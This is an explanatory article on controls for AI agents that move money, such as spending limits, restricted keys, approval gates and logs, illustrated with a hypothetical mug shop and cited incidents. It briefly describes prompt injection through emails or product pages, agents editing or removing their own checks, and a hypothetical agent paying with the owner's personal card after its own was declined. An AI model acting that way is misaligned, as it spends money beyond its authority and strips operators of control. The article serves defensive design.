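# Spending limits, test mode and logging for AI agents that handle money

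## The actions that move money and the controls on them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a payment service, without a person performing each step. Businesses have begun to let agents buy stock, issue refunds, change subscriptions and run advertising. The *operator* is the business or person that deploys the agent and whose money is at stake. A *provider* is the outside service that carries out the action, such as a payment company, card issuer, advertising platform or cloud host. Spending limits, test mode and logs are among the controls that operators and providers use to keep an agent from losing money or sending it to the wrong place.

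In a hypothetical online mug shop, the owner lets an agent buy stock from wholesalers, refund customers, upgrade the shop's software plan, cancel services and run advertisements. She checks the accounts on Sundays. Somewhat similar shops exist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, traces how the company Andon Labs went from one AI-operated vending machine, in the office of the AI developer Anthropic, to AI-run stores and cafes in about a year. In the benchmark *E-Commerce Bench*, an agent runs several simulated online stores for 365 days, negotiating with suppliers, handling returns and managing cash, and tries to maximize its total assets by the end.

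*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, sorts these agents by autonomy. At Level 0 the agent only advises. At Level 3 people set goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions. The mug shop is at Level 2, where the agent acts alone within a policy and a person reviews its work from time to time.

### From the model's request to the provider's answer

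Suppose a customer writes that her $18 mug arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, and the model then produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool (here, one that creates refunds) and gives the payment's identifier and the amount. This doesn't yet move any money because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own. The operator's software reads the request and sends it to the payment company with a *credential*, a key or token that identifies the account and carries permissions. The payment company accepts or declines the request, and the software returns the response to the model, which either produces another tool call or stops.

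Payment companies also supply ready-made tools, so the operator has less code to write. PayPal's *Agent toolkit* covers orders, invoices, subscriptions and disputes. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server that gives an agent access to much of what Stripe offers, including refunds and subscription changes. MCP is an open standard for connecting models to tools. The path stays the same, but more of the software along it belongs to someone other than the operator.

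The owner can place a control at any of three points on that path. She can write "never refund more than $50 without asking me" into the agent's instructions, have her own software check the amount before it sends anything, or have the payment company refuse refunds over the limit. Only the written instruction depends on the model following it. A check in the software would stop an $80 refund regardless of why the model proposed it.

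The other two can still be bypassed. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the check, and an agent whose credential lets it change the payment company's rules could remove the rule first. Stripe addresses the second problem by letting approval rules require a reviewer's consent before anyone creates, changes or deletes an approval rule (*Set up two-party approvals*). Still, the further a control is from the model, the fewer ways the model has to get around it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments, therefore recommends placing hard constraints as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the software that directs the agent misbehaves. But it also notes that controls on the blockchain itself can be rigid, expensive and too public for an institution's policies.

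Sometimes the operator and the provider both control a payment. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards that agents can use, for example, to buy inventory for resale. Each time the agent tries to pay, Stripe can ask the operator's software whether to approve the charge. If the software doesn't answer within the default limit of two seconds, Stripe falls back on the card's own rules. The operator's software can therefore check the charge against the details of the order (this card is for mugs, from this wholesaler), and the provider's rules still apply if that software is down.

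Instructions to the agent are still useful because they can cover conditions that no payment company can check. For example, Stripe can check whether a refund exceeds $50, but not whether the mug being refunded was broken.

### How each action loses money

The five actions differ in what a bad one costs, when the owner finds out and what she can do about it. Contracts vary, so the entries below describe what usually applies, not any particular provider's terms.

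| Action | How it loses money | How soon the loss shows | How far the operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend (buy stock) | Wrong goods, too many of them, too high a price, or a fraudulent seller | The charge shows at once; unsold stock may take weeks to notice | Returns if the supplier agrees; a card dispute if the charge itself was wrong |
| Refund | Money goes to a customer with no claim to it, or goes twice | Quickly in the provider's records, but only if someone compares them with the orders | Poorly: the shop has to ask the customer to pay again |
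| Upgrade | A higher charge every month, or a full year's fee | At the next invoice, sometimes not until renewal | A downgrade ends future charges; the current term may stay payable |
| Cancel | Lost sales, lost data, an old price the shop cannot get back | Minutes for a website; months for a backup service | The shop can often subscribe again, but lost sales and deleted data stay lost |
| Advertise | Clicks that bring no buyers, at a cost that grows until someone stops the campaign | Spending shows during the campaign; the bill may come later | Pausing ends new spending; the shop still owes for adverts that ran |

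Upgrades and advertising often create a *commitment*, an obligation to pay later, such as an annual plan or ads that the platform bills for after they run. The bank balance can look healthy because it doesn't yet reflect this debt.

Even a simple card purchase takes time to become final. According to Stripe, a purchase usually settles one to two days after the card authorisation, and the settled amount can differ from the authorised one. The operator then has 110 days after the charge clears to submit a dispute. In Stripe's example, a merchant had authorisation for $75 but took $92, and the dispute is over the extra $17. A dispute is little help to an owner whose agent ordered 600 mugs by mistake, because the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

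Refunds look milder than they are, because the shop seems only to hand back what it received. But the mug has usually gone too, and a refund gives up the whole price where a discount gives up part of it. (In an AI-run shop that Anthropic studied, refunds tripled as discounts fell, with no revenue left from the refunded sales.)

Unlike the other actions, cancellation may cost a great deal without any payment. Suppose the agent, told to trim expenses, cancels a $10 hosting plan on a Friday night, and the shop is offline until Monday night. The shop normally sells $400 of mugs a day, so it loses $1,200 in sales to save $10. A spending limit of zero would not have prevented this. The shop can also lose income if the agent cancels a customer's monthly mug subscription.

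Controls that look for money movement can miss a subscription cancellation. According to Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, the operator must by default approve any agent action there that results in live money movement. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover cancelling a subscription, because the cancellation itself moves no money. On Stripe's MCP server, creating a refund is marked "Human confirmation", but updating or cancelling a customer's subscription is not. Stripe's default rules do cover cancelled subscriptions when the agent uses a key that the operator has tagged as an agent's. The same cancellation may therefore wait for a reviewer when the agent uses such a key but go straight through when it works under the owner's own login, unless she has added a rule or turned on tool approval in the application that runs the agent.

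### Four causes of loss

Some losses are simple mistakes. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one at Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. An agent can also reason soundly and still make a mistake when it carries out its decision. Mao and colleagues point to encoding and unit-conversion errors between the agent's intended action and the resulting transaction. Stripe's card records make a unit error easy because they express $75.00 as 7500. An agent that reads or writes that field in whole dollars is wrong by a factor of 100.

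An agent stuck in a loop repeats an action that may have been right the first time. For example, if the refund tool times out, the agent may conclude that the refund failed and try again. After twenty attempts, the customer has received $360 for an $18 mug, though each refund was well under the $50 threshold. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) points out that authorisation usually judges one transaction at a time, so a series of valid transactions can break the intended limits through repetition, splitting a large sum into small ones, or timing. Catching a loop requires a count or a running total. Stripe's approval rules can include a condition on the number of requests within a set period, and for its cards Stripe suggests checking for unusually many attempts in a short time.

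An outsider who stands to gain may try to manipulate the agent. The best-known technique is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a supplier's product page, and the model treats it as an instruction. Mao and colleagues consider this the most direct threat to an agent's integrity and note that in finance the attacker can profit from the resulting transaction. Because of this risk, Stripe warns operators to take care when combining its MCP server with others. Cruder methods may also work. The survey by Mao and colleagues lists persuasion and anchoring (opening with an extreme figure so that later offers seem reasonable) among the ways to get an agent to accept a bad deal in a negotiation.

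An agent may also exceed its authority to finish a task. For example, the owner wants 200 mugs in stock by Friday. The agent's card is declined, so it pays with the owner's personal card, which it finds saved in the wholesaler's account. Nobody deceived the agent, and it made no arithmetic error. An instruction probably works least well in this case, because the agent had the instruction and acted against it. The agent's access matters more, and operators tend to leave it with too much. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to close them. He expects that providers will have to supply the remedy, such as permissions that expire automatically.

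These losses can look identical in the accounts. Refunds of $360 to one customer might come from a misplaced digit, a retry loop, a fraudulent email or an agent determined to close a complaint, and each cause needs a different fix.

### The controls, and what their supporters fear

A *spending limit* is the most an agent may spend per transaction, per period or in total. A *hard limit* blocks any transaction that would exceed it, while a *soft limit* only sends a warning. The total depends on which charges count and when they are counted. Stripe notes, for example, that tips and fees that arrive later can push a card past its limit.

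A *restricted credential* is a key, token or card that permits only specified actions, amounts, recipients or dates. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, a full secret key can do anything in the account, while a restricted key starts with no permissions and the operator grants it read or write access to each kind of record. An *allowlist* is a list of the only recipients or actions the operator permits, such as three wholesalers.

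*Test mode*, or a sandbox, is a copy of a provider's service that processes requests without moving real money. *Live mode* is the real service. Stripe's *API keys* describes separate keys for the two modes, and requests in one mode cannot access objects in the other.

An *approval gate* makes an action wait until a person accepts or rejects it. Sequence, a financial service that lets agents initiate transfers, holds the transfer, sends the account holder a link with the agent's stated reason, and denies the request if nobody answers within 24 hours. A gate can also control when an agent receives a credential. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how the company's Link wallet releases a one-time-use card to the agent only after the person has approved the purchase.

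An *audit log* is a record that lets others check who requested what, when, under which permission and with what result. It is more useful if the agent cannot write to it; Lightspark's *Approvals & audit* makes the payment company's system responsible for the approval state and the audit history, even when the agent runs elsewhere. *Reconciliation* means checking the agent's record of its transactions against the provider's records.

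An operator could use all of these controls at once, and many will use several, but every control has drawbacks. Mao and colleagues note that loose spending policies let large unauthorised transactions through, while tight ones obstruct legitimate work. Which control deserves the most trust depends on what one considers the main danger, and there are five different views on that.

Supporters of spending limits fear unlimited losses. They doubt that anyone can list every possible error in advance, so they would cap the total whatever the cause. Supporters of restricted credentials worry less about the amount at risk than about giving the agent powers it doesn't need, such as closing the hosting account. Supporters of starting in test mode worry that operators who go live without having watched the agent work will lose real money each time they discover a mistake. Supporters of human approval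 worry about single actions that nobody can undo. Supporters of logging with later correction think most individual errors are small and repairable. They worry more about errors that continue for months before anyone looks, and they object to halting the agent at every step to prevent errors that would have been easy to fix.

The position opposed to all five is that an operator should rely mainly on the agent's own judgement. On this view, the controls themselves are the danger, because a rule written in March can block the right purchase one night in December, while the owner is asleep and the shop runs out of mugs.

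## The case for spending limits

An operator who tries to list every way an agent can lose money will leave some out. The owner of the mug shop might prepare for retry loops and fraudulent emails, then lose money because a wholesaler quotes its prices per mug but sells only by the crate of 144. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents give attackers many openings and that preventing every failure is hard. Supporters of spending limits argue that the owner can still decide in advance how much a failure may cost her, even if she can't predict what will go wrong.

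A spending limit works even before anyone knows why an agent is overspending. A limit of $1,000 holds whether the agent misread a price, got stuck in a loop, believed a fraudster or ignored its instructions. Enforcing it also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a purchase was sensible. Hua and colleagues distinguish rules that a program can check against a record of the agent's actions, which include caps on each payment or on total spending, from rules that someone has to interpret, such as "don't waste money".

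A known maximum also lets the owner give the agent more freedom within it. If the agent can lose at most $800 in a weekend, she may be happy to let it try a new wholesaler while she is away. Without a limit, she would have to trust it with everything in the account.

### Limits on a purchase, a period and a total

A limit per transaction caps the size of each payment. It is good at catching misplaced decimal points, such as a $75 order that goes out as $7,500, but it doesn't limit the number of payments. A limit per period caps the amount spent in a day, week or month, then resets. A total limit caps all spending and doesn't reset automatically. The simplest version is a prepaid card with $500 on it, which stops working when the money is gone, until the owner adds more.

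To enforce a limit on spending over a period, software has to add up what the agent has already spent in that period. In *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, Airre and Lijour write the rule as a test that a new payment passes only if the period's total, including that payment, does not exceed the limit. If the agent has spent $170 today under a $200 daily limit, a $25 purchase passes and a $40 purchase fails, although both would pass a $50 limit per purchase.

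A soft spending limit warns the owner when a payment exceeds it but doesn't block the payment. A warning sent at 18:20 on Friday does little good if the owner doesn't read it until Monday.

The main reason to use soft limits is that a badly set hard limit can stop work that should have gone ahead. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal uses both kinds in the system through which its staff and software reach AI models. PayPal starts a new budget in "shadow mode", where the system logs what the budget would have refused but refuses nothing. Administrators can then set the budget to block requests, and can also set notifications at chosen thresholds. These budgets cover the cost of using AI models, but the same sequence would also suit purchases from shops, provided the shadow period is short and someone reads the log.

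PayPal's engineers also designed the system to refuse a request if it can't evaluate a budget that is set to block spending. Allowing the request would remove the limit during an outage, and a fault that breaks the counter may well also make the agent misbehave.

### One weekend with a faulty agent

Suppose the owner sets limits of $50 per purchase, $200 a day and $1,000 a month. At 18:00 on Friday the agent develops a fault and starts buying things the shop doesn't need. Nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. In the worst case, the agent had spent nothing earlier that month and now spends as much as its limits allow.

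| Limits in force | How the worst case arises | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per purchase, no other limit | One purchase a minute for 3,780 minutes | $189,000 |
| All three, with days counted by calendar date | $200 on each of Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday | $800 |
| All three, with days counted as rolling 24-hour periods | $200 at 18:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday | $600 |

On its own, the limit per purchase does almost nothing here, although it looks like the strictest of the three because it is the smallest number. It only makes the agent split its spending into purchases of $50 or less.

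The other two results differ by $200 because a calendar limit resets at midnight. Under a calendar limit, the agent can spend $200 at 23:59 and another $200 at 00:01. A rolling limit counts whatever the agent spent in the preceding 24 hours, so the agent can't spend the second $200 until a day after the first. Rolling limits are better for an operator who wants to predict the worst case, but calendar limits are easier to compare with a bank statement. The owner should at least find out which kind her provider uses and in which time zone its day begins.

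The monthly limit never takes effect in this weekend because the daily limit stops the agent first. It would matter if the owner went on holiday for two weeks. Fourteen days at $200 come to $2,800, and the monthly limit would stop the agent at $1,000. (If the month ended in the middle of the holiday, the agent could use up two monthly limits, or $2,000.)

Suppose the owner splits the work among ten agents and gives each one these limits. The worst case becomes $8,000 with calendar days, $6,000 with rolling days, and $1.89 million with only the per-purchase limit. All ten could easily fail together, since they probably run on the same model and follow the same instructions. An owner who adds agents therefore needs to limit the whole group's spending or lower each agent's limits every time the group grows.

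To decide how high a limit should be, Airre and Lijour weigh interrupted work against money at risk. They minimise the total cost αB^(−β) + λB, where B is the budget. The first term is the cost of interruptions, which falls as the budget grows, at a rate set by β (between 0 and 1). In the second term, λ is the cost of exposing one more dollar to loss. The total cost is lowest when B = (αβ/λ)^(1/(β+1)).

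With invented values of α = 160, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the best budget is $400, where interruptions cost $8 and exposure costs $4. With a budget of $100, the total cost would be $17, mostly from interruptions, and with $1,600 it would be $20, mostly from exposure. Airre and Lijour assume the shape of this curve and don't estimate it from data, so the mug shop can't use the formula to choose a budget. But the formula suggests that an operator should count how often the agent stops for lack of money, since that count is most likely to show that a limit is too low.

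### When agents share a budget

A group of agents can exceed a shared spending limit even if each agent's software checks the shared balance before paying. Suppose two agents share a budget with $50 left. Both check the balance in the same second, find enough for a $40 purchase, and buy. The shop has now spent $80, although both checks were correct at the time.

The software can prevent this by reserving the money when it checks the budget. When the first request for $40 arrives, the software lowers the available balance to $10 in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Only $10 is then available for the second request, so the software refuses it before anything reaches the wholesaler. Afterwards, the software adjusts the reserved amount to match the actual charge. If the wholesaler charged only $37, the software returns the other $3 to the budget.

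Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the fault with agents that spend money on model usage. Agents sharing a budget overspent in 30 of 30 runs when there was no lock to make each request wait until the previous one had finished with the balance. Three versions that handled the balance properly, including an ordinary counter with a lock, overspent in none of their 30 runs each. A single agent with a four-line counter never overspent either, so the mug shop doesn't need elaborate software to limit one agent. Once a second agent draws on the same money, the balance needs careful handling, and programmers forget locks. Khan's solution is a library for the programming language Rust that stops a program from compiling if it tries to spend the same budget twice.

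A reservation is also useful when something crashes halfway. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a software layer between a model and the tools it calls, handles outside actions in three steps: prepare, dispatch and settle. It first records what the agent intends to do and reserves the authority to do it, then sends the request to the provider, and finally records the outcome. If the system crashes between sending and settling, the local records don't show whether the payment went through, so the software marks the action as unknown. On restart, it may request a receipt from the provider if the provider's integration supports that, but it may not assume that the payment failed or simply send it again.

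In this situation, a timed-out refund turned into twenty refunds for one $18 mug. A daily limit of $200 would have stopped the loop after eleven refunds totaling $198, while Zhang's rule would have stopped it after the first.

When it is unclear whether a payment went through, the cautious choice is to keep the money reserved until someone has checked with the provider. Khan's library goes further and counts the reserved amount as spent whenever a call fails, so that bookkeeping mistakes lead to spending too little. The drawback of this caution is that a few unclear payments can use up a day's budget without buying anything.

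Reserving money for a request to an AI model is harder because the price depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance. The software therefore has to reserve a high estimate. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of a call, and a method that adjusts as it goes lowered the median to 2.11 times. Suppose an agent has $100, and each job costs $4 but reserves $20. The agent can run only five jobs at a time, although it could afford twenty-five. Operators may be tempted to lower the estimates so that more jobs can run, but this makes the limit unreliable.

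Agents also hand work to other agents. The mug shop's main agent might have $200 for the day and give a sub-agent an $80 allowance to order packaging. If the main agent keeps its $200, the two can spend $280 between them. Concordat, a code library for controlling agents, avoids this by taking the sub-agent's $80 out of the main agent's budget, which leaves the main agent $120. A sub-agent also can't have an unlimited budget for anything its parent agent has a limit on (Sikaroudi, 2026).

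Version 0.0.3 got the subtraction wrong because it accepted negative amounts. An agent with $200 could hand over an allowance of −$100 and end up with $300, since 200 − (−100) = 300. That version also kept running after the dollar budget had reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. These faults are a good reason to test a limit by trying to break it with negative amounts, zero, and several requests at once.

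Concordat automatically counts the agent's tool calls and its *tokens* (the pieces of text by which model companies bill). It has no price data, so the operator's own application has to report each dollar amount. If the programmer forgets to report purchases made through one tool, Concordat never deducts them from the dollar budget. A limit inside the operator's software covers only the spending reported to that software.

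### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Most of the case so far rests on arithmetic and examples of invented shops. Khan adds some real-world evidence by cataloguing 63 confirmed incidents in which agents went over budget between 2023 and 2026.

Khan selected agent projects from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and users report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned overspending. That gave 21 projects. He searched their fault reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 were confirmed, user-reported overruns. The other 47 were mostly gaps that developers acknowledged and requests for budget features that didn't exist. A second person classified the reports independently, and agreement between the two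 sets of classifications was high (0.837 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries. In another 22, users couldn't clearly see what they were spending. Twelve came from software with no overall budget setting, or with one that had stopped working without warning, and 11 involved agents that passed work to other agents. These counts are rough, because the two raters agreed only moderately (0.44) on the cause of each entry.

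The sums were mostly modest. The largest was about $2,150, which one user reported as unintended spending. Another user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days when the agent got stuck in a loop. Developers often repaired the faults quickly, sometimes the same day, but Khan found no case in which anyone caught the overrun before it cost a user money. People rarely report a loss that didn't happen, though, so such cases would seldom appear in the reports.

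The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan acknowledges that he selected projects partly because they had budget problems, and the catalogue leaves out companies that keep their fault reports private. He later looked at 20 popular agent projects without selecting for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. That makes it less likely that the first 21 were unusual, though only one person classified the reports this time.

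All the incidents also concern bills for model usage, not purchases made by agents. Loops and missing budget settings would presumably cause the same problem with purchases, and the amounts could be larger, since a single wholesale order can cost more than days of model usage.

Khan also ran experiments on these faults. Several popular agent frameworks let operators limit the number of steps an agent takes, and operators have used this in place of a spending limit. In his tests, with a cap of about half a cent, agents under step limits spent more than ten times the cap in the worst case, because some models give much longer answers than others. Tools that tracked dollars did better, but they checked spending only after each call had returned, so they allowed one call too many. Every run stayed under the cap only when the tool checked the budget before each call and reserved money for it.

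Khan concludes that limits in different places complement each other, and that an operator with a lot at stake might use several. A limit at the provider is harder to get around, but it can count only that provider's charges. The cloud company Amazon Web Services, for example, can cut off a session that goes over budget. It can't, according to Khan, divide that budget among several agents in the session or include what they spend elsewhere, but the operator's software can do both.

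For the mug shop, this means a limit on the card, another on the advertising account and a running total in the shop's own software. Suppose the card and the advertising account each allow $200 a day. Without the running total, the agent can spend $400 a day, and each provider's records will show that the agent stayed within that provider's limit.

### Circle's wallet limits and the Lobstar Wilde transfer

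Circle, which issues USDC and EURC, offers one of the more complete sets of provider limits. USDC is a *stablecoin*, a digital token that its issuer intends to keep worth one dollar, and EURC is the euro equivalent. An operator can give an agent a Circle wallet with caps per transaction, day, week and month. An operator who sets any caps must set all four, and none may exceed the cap for the next longer period. If the operator sets none, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month.

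That default may be the most useful part of the design, because many operators never change a default. An operator who forgets to set a limit on a Circle wallet risks about $100 a month. To change a limit, the operator has to enter a one-time code that Circle sends by email, which is a safeguard only if the agent can't read the email.

Circle documents several gaps in its limits. They apply only on the live network, so an operator can't try them out on the test network first. They cover only two tokens, USDC and EURC. They also apply only to requests that go through Circle. On a blockchain, a wallet's owner can grant someone else an *allowance*, which is permission to withdraw up to a certain amount later. If the owner granted an allowance before the operator set the limits, the other party can still use it without going through Circle's checks.

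The restriction to two currencies would have mattered in the best-known case of an agent giving money away. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an employee of OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. A user on X wrote that his uncle had tetanus and asked for 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him all of its Lobstar tokens and wrote afterwards that it had meant to send four dollars.

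Sources disagree about the size of the loss. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives $441,000. The software company Edge & Node reports that the recipient sold the tokens almost immediately for around $40,000, because there were too few buyers to support a higher price.

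SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports Pash's explanation that the agent's session had crashed and that the agent had forgotten about the tokens it held when it sent the whole balance. Edge & Node adds that his review ruled out a deliberate prompt injection. An operator would have been unlikely to predict this failure, but a hard limit of $50 per transfer would have stopped it at any of the three valuations. Edge & Node makes much the same point about the missing limit on transaction size.

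Edge & Node also acknowledges that the episode may have been a marketing stunt, and argues that this doesn't matter because the failure is real either way. That is a fair argument that such a transfer can happen, but an episode that may have been staged doesn't help estimate how often agents do this by accident.

However, a spending limit would have stopped the transfer only if it covered the token the agent sent. A cap on SOL would not have stopped it, and neither would caps like Circle's, since the agent sent neither SOL nor a stablecoin. An estimate of the worst-case loss based on the $50,000 that Pash put in would also have been too low, because most of the value arrived later as a gift. To cover such cases, a limit has to apply to everything in the wallet, including tokens the operator never bought, and the software needs a price for each of them. If a token has no reliable price, the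 operator could block all transfers of it.

### Advertising platforms treat a daily budget as an average

Advertising platforms usually treat a daily budget of $100 as an average, and may charge more than that on days when they expect better results.

Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* limits most campaigns to twice the daily budget on any one day and 30.4 times that budget in a month (30.4 is the average number of days in a month). Meta may spend up to 75% over the daily budget in a day, but no more than seven times the daily budget in a week, according to a notice to advertisers quoted in Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility*. The daily margin was previously 25%. Zenvia, a company that supports Meta advertisers, says the week runs from Sunday to Saturday. For ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI allows twice the daily budget in a day and seven times that budget over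 seven days. Apple's *Manage budgets* allows spending to exceed the daily budget on a given day, but caps the month at 30.4 times that budget.

| Platform | Most in one day on a $100 budget | Most over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ads | $200 (most campaigns) | $3,040 a month |
| Meta | $175 | $700 a week |
| ChatGPT Ads | $200 | $700 over seven days |
| Apple Ads | More than $100 | $3,040 a month |

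In the faulty weekend example, the agent starts a useless campaign on Google at 18:00 on Friday with a daily budget of $100, and the owner stops it at 09:00 on Monday. Google can charge her up to $800 for those four dates, twice the $400 maximum she might expect from the daily budget.

To keep Google within her own limits of $200 a day and $1,000 a month, she has to calculate the daily budget from those limits. The daily limit allows a budget of $100, but the monthly limit allows only $32.89 ($1,000 divided by 30.4). So she should set the budget at $32, which keeps spending to at most $64 a day and $973 a month.

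That calculation holds only while the budget stays the same. According to Google's *How budget changes take effect*, the limit for a day depends on the highest budget set that day. If the agent raises the budget from $32 to $1,000 and puts it back five minutes later, Google may still charge up to $2,000 that day. OpenAI applies the same rule to ads in ChatGPT.

Smaller changes can break the monthly limit as well. According to Google's *About spending limits*, when an advertiser changes the budget during the month, Google plans the rest of the month around the new budget multiplied by the remaining days. Suppose the agent spends $32 a day for the first 20 days of a 30-day month, or $640, and then raises the daily budget to $100. Google will aim to spend another $1,000 in the last ten days, bringing the month to $1,640, though no single day's spending looks alarming. An advertising budget doesn't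 really limit an agent that can edit it, so who may change a limit is as important as the amount.

### Losses that stay under the limit

Limits usually count payments, so they can miss a commitment. Suppose the agent signs the shop up for design software at $45 a month with a minimum term of one year. The card company sees a $45 charge, which is under every limit, but the shop has committed to paying $540 in total. A lease, like the one on Andon Market's premises, creates the same problem on a larger scale. Blocking the card when later bills arrive doesn't help, because the shop still owes the money and may owe late fees too.

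The owner could count the full $540 against the $50 limit on the day the agent signs, just as software reserves money before a purchase, and the limit would then block the contract. Circle does this with blockchain allowances granted through its service. An allowance is a permission to withdraw money, and it counts at its full amount when the agent requests it, even if nobody withdraws the money. This is harder with ordinary contracts because the card company doesn't know the minimum term. The shop's software has to get it from the contract, and in practice it would probably ask the agent to read it. If the agent overlooked the minimum term when it signed, it may overlook it again. A safer rule would let the agent buy only from sellers whose terms the owner has read.

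Small purchases can also add up without reaching a limit. An agent that orders $30 of unnecessary packaging samples every day stays under limits of $50 a purchase, $200 a day and $1,000 a month, but wastes almost $11,000 a year. Lower limits would reduce the waste, but they would also block useful purchases of the same size. Airre and Lijour argue that the software should also verify why the agent is paying. In their design, a separate program checks each payment against an invoice, quote or subscription record, and against a purpose the operator approved beforehand. That would stop payments for goods nobody ordered, but not for the packaging samples if "packaging" is an approved purpose, because the agent did order them and the invoices are real.

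Money can also leave the shop without any purchase. A card limit covers only what the agent buys with the card, while refunds usually go out through the company that takes customers' payments. If the agent wrongly refunds 30 mugs at $18 each in one day, the shop loses $540, and none of it counts toward the card's $200 limit. Refunds therefore need their own limit, and so do discounts and store credit. But with separate limits, the agent could still shift from one kind of giveaway to another, much as refunds tripled in one AI-run shop while discounts fell. The owner could instead set a single daily limit on everything the agent gives away.

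She would then have to decide how much a gift counts toward the limit. Suppose the agent calms an angry customer with a voucher for one mug, which sells for $18 and cost the shop $7. No money moves that day. A $200 limit allows 11 of these vouchers if she counts them at the selling price and 28 if she counts them at cost. The selling price is the safer choice for a mug that would otherwise have sold, as most of them would have in December.

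## The case for restricted credentials

No spending limit could have stopped the mug shop's agent from cancelling the hosting plan. Supporters of restricted credentials would have prevented the cancellation by not giving the agent a login for the hosting company. If an agent's credential doesn't permit an action, the provider refuses the request, whatever led the agent to make it.

The same reasoning applies to other harms that a spending limit doesn't prevent. An agent might delete customer records, change the bank account that receives the shop's income, or give up an old price that a supplier no longer offers. The owner only has to ask whether an agent that answers emails needs the power to do these things, without estimating how likely each one is.

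Security engineers use the term *least privilege* for the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. It matters more for agents than for ordinary software. A program that only emails receipts will not issue refunds even if its key permits them, though someone who steals the key could. An agent with the same key might issue a refund because a customer's email contained an instruction to do so.

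### Permissions on a Stripe key

A restricted Stripe key has a setting of None, Read or Write for each resource, such as customers, invoices, subscriptions and payouts. Write access includes read access and lets the agent create, change and delete records. If the agent requests something its key doesn't permit, Stripe returns an error.

The key's permissions also determine which tools the agent gets from Stripe's agent toolkit, a code library that turns some of Stripe's functions into tools for a model. If the key can only read subscriptions, the agent has no tool for cancelling them.

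The key may still permit more than the tools do, because the toolkit doesn't include everything Stripe offers. An agent that can write and run its own code could use the key without the toolkit. The owner should therefore judge what the agent can do by its key rather than by its list of tools.

A single permission can cover very different actions. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*, write access to subscriptions covers creating, changing, pausing and cancelling them. An agent given this access to pause a customer's monthly mug subscription during a holiday can also cancel the subscription, or raise it from one mug a month to twelve and the bill from $18 to $216. Similarly, an agent that needs write access to customers to correct an email address can also delete the customer or add credit to the customer's balance.

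Stripe suggests checking the log of successful requests to find out which permissions a key needs. The operator can also give a key broad permissions in a sandbox, test everything and then remove the permissions that the application didn't use. Both methods work well for an ordinary program, which will probably make the same kinds of request next month. An agent's past requests are a weaker guide, because a new kind of complaint may lead the agent to make requests it has never made before.

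If the owner is unsure whether the agent needs a permission, she should leave it out. A missing permission causes an error, and she can add it the same day, but an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until the agent misuses it.

### An agent that answers billing questions

Customers write to the mug shop to ask why their card shows two charges, when their subscription renews, or whether a refund has gone through. An agent can answer these questions with read access to four resources. The second column shows how the permissions change if the agent may also issue refunds of up to $40.

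| Setting | To answer questions | To refund up to $40 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Read | Read |
| Subscriptions | Read | Read |
| Invoices | Read | Read |
| Charges, including refunds | Read | Write |
| Everything else | None | None |
| Approval rule | Not needed | Refunds over $40 need approval |

An agent with only read access can look up past records, and it can also preview an upcoming invoice when a customer asks what her next bill will be, because Stripe requires only read access to invoices for this.

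A read-only agent can still do harm. Its access to customer records extends beyond the person who wrote the email, so someone might trick it into revealing another customer's details. The shop's software can reduce this risk by looking up the sender's records itself and giving the agent only those. The agent might also promise a refund that the owner feels obliged to pay.

Stripe's reference puts changing and cancelling refunds under write access to charges, and creating a refund presumably requires the same permission. That permission also covers capturing a charge, which means collecting a payment that the customer's bank has already authorised. An agent that only needs to issue refunds would therefore also be able to collect authorised payments.

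None of the permissions in the reference includes an amount. A key that permits an $18 refund for one mug also permits a $1,800 refund to a cafe that bought a hundred. The shop therefore has to enforce the $40 maximum with either a check in its own software or one of Stripe's approval rules. A rule can target refunds above a certain amount and either hold them for approval or block them.

If the agent uses a key that the operator has tagged as an agent's, every refund waits for approval by default. The owner would have to relax that rule to let refunds of up to $40 through. Bu and Rajpurkar demonstrated this for Stripe in *Developer keynote*, with a threshold of $100. Their agent refunded one customer $50 without review, while a $250 refund to another customer waited until Rajpurkar approved it. The payment company Checkout.com also puts refund thresholds in a separate set of rules, according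 to *Configure account rules* (2025).

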